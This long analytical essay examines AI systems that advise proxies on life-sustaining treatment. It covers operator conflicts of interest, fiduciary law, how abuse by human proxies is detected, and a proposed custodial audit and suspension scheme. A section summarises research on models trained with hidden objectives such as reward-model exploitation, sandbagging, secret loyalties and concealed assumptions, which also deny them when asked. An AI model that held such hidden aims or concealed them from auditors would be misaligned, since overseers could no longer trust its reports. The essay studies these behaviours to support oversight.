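In one experiment from *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a social media post that tagged an AI company, then estimated the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the post tagged its developer, Anthropic, than when it tagged other companies. GPT-5.5's estimate was no different when the post tagged OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when it tagged Google. A bias that small would seldom change a treatment decision, but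 it could when the estimate is close to a threshold.

The identity a model is given may matter more than who trained it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models associated good words more strongly with the company that matched the identity researchers had assigned them. Models told that they were "Kingo", a fictional system, preferred Kingo's fictional maker. A general-purpose model given an operator's brand name might therefore favour that operator somewhat, even without being told to. However, word associations are very different from treatment decisions, and nobody has tested whether the effect carries over.

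Models also share a preference for text that other models wrote. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed earlier data in which five models and human readers chose between product descriptions. The models picked GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, and people picked them 36% of the time. The models showed no additional preference for their own writing, though the data could have revealed quite a small one. The author runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but worked from the original researchers' publicly available figures. If the librarian's file contains her own untidy letters and a fluent statement of values that a chatbot drafted for her, this shared preference might lead a predictor from any company to give the statement too much weight.

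None of these experiments involved a patient who lacked capacity. The hospital or insurer that operates the system may gain directly from a decision about one woman's feeding tube, while the company that makes a general-purpose model has little to gain, so the operator's settings deserve more scrutiny than the developer's interests.

### How the law treats human proxies with an interest

The simplest legal response to a conflict of interest is to exclude the person who has it. The Utah Code's *Power of attorney for health care* (2025) bars the owners, operators, employees and contractors of a nursing home or assisted living facility from being health-care agents for anyone who lives or receives care there, unless they are family or belong to that person's household. It also bars them from witnessing the document that appoints the agent. The exception for family is practical, because most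 relatives are also heirs, and a law that disqualified everyone who might inherit would leave few people to serve.

This rule does not stop a care home from advising a resident's agent. A care-home manager who could not be the stroke patient's agent could buy a predictor, choose its threshold, and give its recommendation to the patient's daughter. This would not break the rule, because the daughter is a lawful proxy and the software only advises her. The rule also doesn't cover hospitals or insurers. Legislators could close much of this gap by barring anyone who could not serve as a person's agent from configuring a system that advises the agent.

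Bans on self-dealing limit what a proxy may do after being appointed. English trust law is especially strict. In a 1726 case, a landlord refused to renew a lease that a trustee held for a child, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. The court made him hold it for the child, even though the child could not have obtained it and nobody had shown any dishonesty. American law on financial powers of attorney is more relaxed. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, the holder must normally avoid conflicts that impair their impartiality, but is not liable merely because they also benefit when they act carefully and in the person's interest. A daughter who will inherit her mother's house can therefore pay for a new roof out of her mother's savings.

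A trust company that holds the bus driver's power of attorney owes him these duties even if its software chooses investments that earn the company extra fees. A vendor that only sells software to his care home usually owes him no such duties. Its contract is with the home, which can ask for any settings it wants.

Disclosure works when the person can respond to it. The librarian can read that a trust company charges 1% a year and decide to appoint it anyway. After her stroke, disclosure would have to go to someone else, and it would need to include more than the operator's name. A proxy who learns that the hospital has a financial interest knows only that she should be suspicious. If she also learns that the hospital raised the threshold from 50% to 60% this year and that her mother's estimate is 57%, she can see that her mother falls below the threshold only because the hospital raised it.

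Utah already has a form of independent review for patients who have nobody to decide for them, carried out by a physician who isn't treating them and the hospital's ethics committee. This makes the decision independent of the treating clinician but not of the hospital's finances, since many committee members work there. A review of an AI system would need reviewers whose employer doesn't save money when treatment is refused.

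### Making the operator owe loyalty

Several legal scholars would extend fiduciary duties to AI, although they disagree about who should bear them. Brown (2025) recounts in *AI and trusteeship* that Zhaoyi Li has suggested an AI system on a company board might one day bear such duties itself. Li acknowledges that users often cannot see how a system reasons and that directors might defer to it too much, and wants a human to remain involved.

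Brown objects that a fiduciary must have legal personality and a human conscience. Software can keep a trust's records and analyse its investments, Brown argues, but the trustee must exercise the discretion. An AI system could learn to check a bidder's finances, so Brown's example of a trustee who must refuse the highest bid for a property because the bidder may be unable to pay is not convincing. The objection about personality is stronger. A duty of loyalty restrains people who can profit from disloyalty and whom a court can order to repay. When a hospital raises a threshold, the hospital profits, so a duty on the software would restrain the wrong party.

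*AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, 2026) avoids this problem by placing the duties on the deployer, the company that offers the system to users. Whether the duties apply would depend on how the company designs and markets the system, how the system presents itself, and how people rely on it. A deployer bound by them could not engage in self-dealing, take kickbacks, exploit users' emotional reliance on the system, or escape the duties through standard terms of service. Marks thinks courts can begin imposing these duties now, without new legislation, because judges have long decided case by case whether an unfamiliar relationship creates them.

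This theory fits the librarian's companion well, since she has confided in it for six years and its maker presumably encouraged her to. The woman with the stroke, however, never used the hospital's predictor and may not have known it existed, so she placed no trust in it. Because her daughter is the user, a duty that arises from a user's trust might protect the daughter's interests but not those of the patient, whose life is at stake. To protect the patient, courts would have to hold that the operator owes loyalty to the person the decision is about, even when someone else uses the system.

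In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman propose that a designer first identify whose interests the system must serve and what those interests are, and only then build the system and audit it for loyalty and care. A developer selling to a hospital would have to state at the outset that the patient's interests come before the hospital's. New York University's Information Law Institute, in *AI and Accountability*, treats enforcement as a question still under research, including which institutions could set standards for fiduciary AI and hold systems to them.

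A duty of loyalty would also not guarantee an explanation. Brown notes that English trustees generally don't have to disclose their reasons for a decision. If judges applied that rule to AI operators, an operator could owe a family complete loyalty and still never tell them what the threshold was.

### Removing the interest

The alternative is to have the system run by someone who gains nothing from either answer. For this, an operator's independence from whoever pays for the care matters more than its legal form. A public or non-profit operator has no shareholders but still has to keep to a budget. A national health service that ran a predictor would still have to pay for every ventilator, and a charity hospital with a deficit has the same reason as a commercial one to raise the threshold for recommending treatment.

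A separate organisation could run the predictor for a flat fee per patient, whatever it recommended, but the hospital would still choose the supplier. If two predictors are equally accurate, but one advises against treatment for 30% of patients and the other for 38%, a hospital short of money may renew its contract with the second. Developers would soon learn that predictors sell better if they advise against treatment more often. Someone other than the hospital should therefore choose the supplier and set the threshold, the default and the rule for when to consult the predictor. Howard and colleagues suggest an independent board to oversee how developers build a predictor and how hospitals use it, partly to win the trust of groups who suspect that hospitals ration their care. The board would need power over those settings to reassure the proxies who feared that hospitals would use a predictor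 to deny costly care.

Users could also try to filter out commercial influence themselves. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) proposes passing a chatbot's answer through a second model that strips out promotional content, or asking the same question under several user profiles and discarding whatever varies. These methods suit advertisements, which vary between users. A threshold that applies to every patient in the hospital would produce the same recommendation under every profile, so the filter would not remove it.

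The librarian could also run the system herself by downloading an open model and keeping her conversations on her own computer, without paying a company that gains from her answers. But once she loses capacity, whoever has the computer and password controls the system. If that is her estranged brother, he could also gain from the decision, as her heir. She would do better to leave a sealed copy with a lawyer or another custodian who inherits nothing, with instructions that nobody may add or remove material.

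A patient can also use her advance directive to control the most valuable setting herself, by stating how sure her proxy must be that she would refuse a treatment before withholding it. She could, for example, require 80% for a ventilator she might need for only a week and 60% for one she would need permanently. Few people think about their wishes in percentages, so a planning tool would need plainer questions, such as how many people like her it would be acceptable to treat against their will to avoid letting one die who wanted to live. Her answer would bind a human proxy who used a predictor, and any hospital that applied a different number would be departing from her written instructions.

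## How abuse by a proxy is found, and what would change with an AI system

A threshold in the librarian's directive protects her only if someone finds out when a hospital ignores it, and after a stroke she could not find out herself. The same problem arises with human proxies. A woman with advanced dementia may not know that her son has emptied her savings account, or may be unable to tell anyone if she does. Nearly every way of detecting abuse therefore depends on someone else noticing it.

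### Who notices abuse by a human proxy

Relatives often see the signs. In 2006 a grandson of Brooke Astor, an elderly New York philanthropist, asked a court to appoint a guardian for her. He accused her son, who held her financial power of attorney, of cutting back her medication and doctor's visits while enriching himself from her assets, according to the National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship: Remedy vs. Enabler of Elder Abuse*. But relatives are also often the abusers. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, found that about 20% of the reports on exploitation of older people involved theft by someone they trusted, most often an adult child.

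Banks can see transactions that the family cannot. Guidance from FinCEN (2011) lists warning signs such as a sudden change of power of attorney to a different relative, or a customer whom bank staff can never reach directly. Care staff can see how the proxy treats the person. *Lasting power of attorney*, an article for nurses, describes a 2024 English case in which nurses, carers and social workers were well placed to raise concerns about a daughter who held her mother's power of attorney. The court found that the daughter was coercing her mother and ordered supervised contact between them.

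Courts are supposed to monitor the guardians they appoint. In *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud*, Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023) reviewed the American literature and asked state court officials how they learn of abuse. They identified four routes, all weak. Guardians must file reports and accounts, but some don't, and courts may not fully read the ones they receive. Most states have no formal process for complaints. Adult protective services, the agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults, tell the court about allegations in some states but not in others. Most courts also have no visitors to check on the person at home.

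Even a court that reads the accounts may learn little from them. The National Center for State Courts, which advises American courts, distinguishes a review, an examination and an audit. A review checks whether the accounts arrived on time, and an examination is a quick check of whether they seem complete and reasonable. In an audit, a trained accountant compares them with bank statements and invoices. A guardian who submits plausible invented figures on time would pass the review and probably the examination.

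Auditors in Minnesota's statewide programme check every conservator's first annual account, and later accounts above $10,000 at regular intervals, according to the Minnesota Judicial Branch's *Audit Programs*. Software flags inconsistencies for them to follow up. When a US Senate hearing discussed the programme, the Minnesota Judicial Branch reported that auditors had found concerns such as losses or improper spending in nearly 12% of audited cases. This is not a rate of abuse, because a concern may turn out to be a mistake rather than theft, but it does suggest that courts without auditors miss many problems.

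### What official reviews found

Nobody knows how common abuse by guardians is in the United States. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, concluded this in *Elder Abuse* (2016). Seven years later, none of the state experts whom Teaster and colleagues interviewed could collect figures on confirmed abuse, and many states could not readily count their guardianships. The best national estimate is 1.3 million guardianship cases. In an earlier inquiry, the GAO examined 20 cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. Those cases show how serious abuse can be, but not how often it happens, because investigators chose them from hundreds of allegations.

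Most financial abuse of older people goes unreported. Craft (2015), in *Preventing Exploitation and Preserving Autonomy*, cites a New York study estimating that authorities hear of only one case in 44, and notes that victims with failing memories are less likely to speak out. The estimate may overstate reporting for people who lack capacity, because the researchers interviewed older people "or their proxies", and a proxy who was stealing would hardly have admitted it.

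England and Wales have better figures because a single agency handles concerns about proxies. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) records 13,183 concerns in a year, 17% more than the year before. The agency accepted 28% for investigation and directed the rest elsewhere. Of the investigations it closed, 13% led to court action and 82% needed no further action, because the investigation had solved the problem or the evidence did not support the concern. In one case, a care home was about to evict a resident over unpaid fees. Her appointed agents felt overwhelmed by the choice between selling her house and deferring the payments, but they had stolen nothing from her.

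The average investigation took 198 working days, more than nine months, against a target of 70. That is too long for many patients, because the agency must stop investigating when the patient dies. The agency also cannot recover money itself.

These systems mostly find financial abuse, perhaps partly because transactions leave records. If a daughter refuses a ventilator for her mother because she wants to inherit the house, no asset goes missing and no bank sees anything odd. In England, the Public Guardian would also close the file once the mother died.

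### Why powers of attorney get less scrutiny

A guardianship begins in court, so a judge at least knows it exists. *Addressing Power of Attorney Abuse* (Keilitz, Hannaford-Agor and Hann, 2013) describes American powers of attorney as private contracts that people can usually sign before a notary without registering them anywhere. Unless the document requires the holder to account to someone, nobody routinely checks what the holder does, and courts get involved only when someone brings a claim.

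Much of the lack of oversight of powers of attorney is deliberate. People sign them because they are private and cost less than guardianship, and the experts whom Keilitz and colleagues interviewed wanted to reduce abuse without losing those advantages. The drawback is that an appointed agent who steals may face less scrutiny than a guardian who files a report late. Teaster and colleagues found that press accounts of financial exploitation more often involved powers of attorney than guardianships, though newspapers do not report a representative sample of cases.

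England requires powers of attorney to be registered, but the Public Guardian normally contacts the appointed agents only after someone raises a concern. Court-appointed deputies, by contrast, must report every year on their decisions and on the person's money. At the end of March 2026 the register held 10.6 million powers of attorney, about 165 for every deputy.

The lawyer Ann Stanyer points out that the register does not show which powers are in use, and probably includes people who have died. Its addresses also go out of date. If an appointed agent moves a woman to a care home without telling her family, the family and the Public Guardian may be unable to find her. Stanyer would require banks to notify the register when someone starts using a power, and care homes to notify it when someone who has granted a power moves in. The Public Guardian could then make random checks without waiting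 for someone to become suspicious.

### What an AI system makes easier to check

An investigator can ask a daughter why she refused a feeding tube for her parent, but cannot test whether she would have decided differently without the prospect of an inheritance. Something close to that test is possible with an AI system. If the log contains the patient's file, the operator's instructions and settings, and the exact version of the model, an investigator can run the decision again, then change one fact, such as who pays for the care, and see whether the advice changes.

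A single replay is informative only if the system gives the same answer to the same question. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running ten models five times on each of 352 children's emergency cases. Seven models never changed an answer. One gave the same answer all five times in fewer than 4% of cases, so investigators would learn almost nothing from replaying it once. They could instead run it many times and compare how often it gives each answer.

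Testers can also compare the system's advice across thousands of files, which would reveal biases too small to show up in any one case. Suppose they prepare 2,000 pairs of patient files, and the two files in each pair differ only in the insurer they name. One insurer pays the hospital a fixed sum per stay, and the other pays by the day. The system gives the same advice for both files in 1,800 pairs. In 130 pairs it advises against treatment only when the insurer pays a fixed sum, and in 70 only when the insurer pays by the day.

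The gap is 60 out of 2,000, or 3 percentage points. If the payer made no difference, each of the 200 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √200, about 14. A difference of 60 is about 4.2 standard errors, and one at least that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 such tests. No single family could detect this, because each family has one file and one payer. Replaying one patient's file with a different payer would not be enough either, because a change in the advice could be one of the inconsistencies that also occur in the other direction.

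Ordinary hospital records would be a much weaker test because, unlike paired cases, they leave room for chance and for differences between patients. Suppose the hospital compared 2,000 real patients of each insurer, and the system advised against treatment for about 40% of them. A 3-point gap between the insurers would be only about 1.9 standard errors, and the hospital could reply that one insurer's patients were older or sicker.

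Researchers already run tests of this kind. Aljohani and colleagues added one line to each emergency case, such as the family's insurance status, and told the models to ignore such facts. Across all the added facts, the most consistent model, a small one that the researchers had trained for the task, changed its urgency rating in about 5% of cases. The least consistent changed its rating in 41%, and some much larger models did far worse than the small one. The small model rated children as less urgent in 7.7% of cases when told they had commercial insurance, and in 4.0% when told they had none.

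Bias can run in a direction that testers don't expect. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) had a GPT-5 model choose 30,618 times between two patients with the same medical need. Being a major donor lowered a patient's chance of selection from 50% to 32%, although hospitals have a reputation for favouring donors. A test designed only to catch favouritism towards donors would have missed this. The model also chose the patient presented first 77% of the time, so testers need to vary the order.

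A system could pass a paired test by ignoring everything in the file. Aljohani and colleagues guarded against this by adding facts that should change the result. When they added a seizure, their own model raised the urgency in every case. Testers of a preference predictor could add a clear written refusal of the treatment and check that the prediction changes.

### What an AI system makes harder

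A dishonest human proxy usually harms one patient, and although human proxies make many mistakes, they don't all make the same one at once. An AI system could repeat the same mistake with many patients. If the system with the 3-point gap advised 50,000 patients, all covered by the fixed-sum insurer, it would advise against treatment for about 1,500 more of them than if the other insurer covered them.

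The system's explanations would probably not mention the insurer. They might accurately cite the patient's age, her prognosis and her remarks about independence, even though the payer was the deciding factor. Basu's experiments found a similar gap between the factors stated in models' output and the factors that change their advice. A reviewer who reads one explanation at a time could approve all 1,500 without noticing the payer's influence.

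Updates to an AI system can destroy the evidence. If the developer replaces the model in June without telling anyone, an investigator who replays a decision from May is testing a different system, though the product may have the same name and look the same to the staff who use it. Someone therefore has to keep each version working for as long as a family might question its decisions.

The operator of an AI system normally holds its logs, like a guardian who writes the only copy of the accounts. In one of the Public Guardian's investigations, the appointed agents failed to provide accounts, and the agency obtained evidence from financial institutions. An investigator who suspects a hospital's AI system may have no comparable outside source of evidence.

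A relative can also corrupt a personalised predictor without touching the software, by forging messages or choosing which genuine ones to supply. This can happen even if the operator is honest, and testing the system on thousands of other patients would not reveal the problem.

### Audits for hidden objectives

A paired test requires the auditor to suspect something specific, such as favouritism towards one insurer. Since 2025, researchers have also studied how to find a hidden objective when the auditor does not know what to look for. They train a model to have a hidden objective, then see whether auditors can discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise from 2025 in which three of four human teams discovered that a model was secretly exploiting flaws in the scoring system used to train it. In another exercise, auditors who could only exchange messages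 with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of flattering users. They then trained the models not to confess. A language model acting as an investigator questioned each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

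Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which had another model write many varied fragments of text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect model. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51% for the kind of training that was easiest for the investigator and 22% for the hardest.

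One model had a hidden behaviour that resembles a bias towards a payer. It gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this by chatting, and tools that inspect a model's internal activity did not help. With a tool that made the model write the user's messages instead of its own, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew where to look. The same method might lead a rigged predictor to invent patients with the favoured insurer, though nobody has tried it.

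These success rates may not carry over to a hospital's system. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour deliberately with a small amount of extra training, which could make it easier to find than a tendency that developed gradually. Their main results also come from one underlying model. But their investigator was a small model, and newer ones are more capable, so auditors could probably do better now.

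*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer method that succeeded on all seven *AuditBench* models tested. But the researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those with strong hidden behaviours. A model had to show its behaviour in response to more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than an ordinary model. A model with a 3-point bias towards an insurer would not have qualified. For small biases with an obvious beneficiary, testing with 2,000 pairs of files works better than an open-ended audit.

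Asking the system what it is doing is unreliable, because it may deny misconduct or confess to misconduct that never happened. The models in *AuditBench* rarely admitted what they were doing. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes models that the UK AI Security Institute trained to silently assume the user is a woman, or a man, and adjust their advice while denying that they know the user's gender. In *Did you lie?* (2026), however, a model with no implanted objective gave false confessions to 4 of 22 questions, and in one of them affirmed that it had a hidden objective.

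### A monitoring scheme

A workable scheme could combine these tests with the methods that already catch abuse by human proxies. It would cover AI systems that advise proxies as well as any that make the decisions themselves.

An independent custodian would hold the logs. Whenever the system gave advice, the operator would immediately send the custodian a record of the patient's file, the source of each document in it, the instructions and settings, the model version, the output, and what the family or doctors then did. Each record would include a hash of the previous one, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters them, so the operator could not rewrite an old record undetected. Hashes cannot reveal advice that the operator never logged, so the custodian would also compare the logs with the hospital's treatment and billing records. Because the records would contain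 intimate letters, the custodian's staff should open them only for a review.

The patient, the proxy, any relative or friend, and any member of staff could ask for a review without first proving anything. The U.S. Department of Justice explains that, under an American model guardianship act, the court identifies people interested in the person's welfare, who receive notice of important changes and act as extra "eyes and ears". The custodian would follow this precedent by notifying such people whenever a system advised withholding life-sustaining treatment. The custodian would also review a random sample of cases, because some patients have nobody to notify. These reviews would continue after the patient's death, unlike the Public Guardian's investigations.

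Every three months, the operator would publish how often staff consulted the system, how often it advised against treatment under each payer, and how often families followed its advice. It would also list every change to the model, threshold or instructions. The custodian would run the paired tests every month, through the same connection that doctors use, with files that the operator had never seen. It should fix the files and the method of analysis beforehand, so that nobody could drop awkward cases later. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of how models choose physicians, did this by computing a hash of its test set before the main run.

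The rules for suspension should also exist before anyone needs them.

| What the custodian finds | What happens |
|---|---|
| A gap between payers of more than three standard errors in a paired test | The system stops giving advice until the custodian has found and removed the cause |
| A change to the model, threshold or instructions that the operator did not announce | The system stops until the custodian has tested the new version |
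| Advice in the hospital's records that is missing from the log | The system stops, and the custodian opens an investigation |
| A prediction that crosses the threshold only because of documents from one person | The prediction for that patient waits until someone else has checked the documents |

The threshold of three standard errors is a compromise between false alarms and missed gaps. With monthly tests, a fair system would have about a 3% chance of a false alarm in a year. At two standard errors, the chance would be about 43%, and hospital staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. At three, the test would still catch a gap like the one in the example about nine times in ten. During a suspension, families would receive the patient's own words without a prediction, and a human successor would take over from any AI proxy.

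In England, the Public Guardian would be the obvious custodian, but its investigations already take almost three times as long as it intends. It would need more staff, which a fee on operators could pay for.

### A biased operator

Suppose a manager at a hospital adds a sentence to the system's instructions in March, telling it to consider the cost of a long stay for patients whose insurer pays a fixed sum, and the hospital does not announce the change. The system stops that day if the custodian catches the change by comparing the new record with the old ones. Otherwise it stops in April, when the test shows the gap of 130 to 70.

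The custodian removes the sentence and runs the 2,000 pairs again. The gap disappears, which establishes that the sentence caused it. The custodian then replays the cases of all 400 patients with the fixed-sum insurer since March. For 26 of them, changing the payer changes the advice from refusing treatment to accepting it. Ordinary inconsistency would explain about 14 of those changes, so the new sentence probably affected 12 patients, but replaying the cases cannot identify which ones. The hospital should tell all 26 families. Some of the patients will have died, so the scheme has limited the harm but not prevented it.

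A cleverer manager would raise the treatment threshold for everybody, so the advice would not depend on the payer and the paired test would find nothing. To detect this, the custodian would need to run the same set of files before and after every change to the system. If the threshold had been raised, some of the advice would switch from treatment to no treatment, and none would switch the other way.

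The manager could also leave the software unchanged and have staff consult it only when families ask for costly treatment. Both tests would then show no problem. The custodian could detect this only by comparing the log with the hospital's records and finding that staff never consulted the system when a family asked to stop treatment.

### A dishonest relative

Suppose the retired bus driver's nephew again supplies only the email that counts against a ventilator, so the predictor estimates a 36% chance that the driver wants one. Without the nephew's documents, the estimate is 69%. Because his documents alone move the estimate below the 50% threshold, the custodian withholds the prediction and contacts the driver's brother and sister. The brother confirms that the email he received is genuine. The sister finds the email that the nephew left out, about accepting a week on a ventilator, and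 the estimate rises to 63%.

This check is easy if the system reads the documents each time it makes a prediction. If the developer fine-tuned a model on them, the custodian would have to train another model without the nephew's material. Inspecting the training data may still be the best defence. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that black-box tests mostly missed models trained to favour a particular politician, even when auditors knew whom to suspect, while checks of the training data found the planted examples. A forged email about ventilators could be harder to find than those examples, because it would look much more like the rest of an old man's correspondence.

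To make forgery harder, the custodian could accept messages only from the email provider or the recipient, with the provider's record of when each was sent. If a nephew wrote from his uncle's account after the uncle's dementia diagnosis, the dates would then look suspicious. But if he lived with his uncle and had spent the year before the diagnosis talking to an AI companion in his uncle's name, the records would be complete and correctly dated, but false. The paired tests would not detect this, because the system would treat the planted conversations exactly as it treats real ones. A former colleague or a care worker would be most likely to uncover the fraud, by reading the uncle's supposed views on ventilators and noticing that they did not sound like him.
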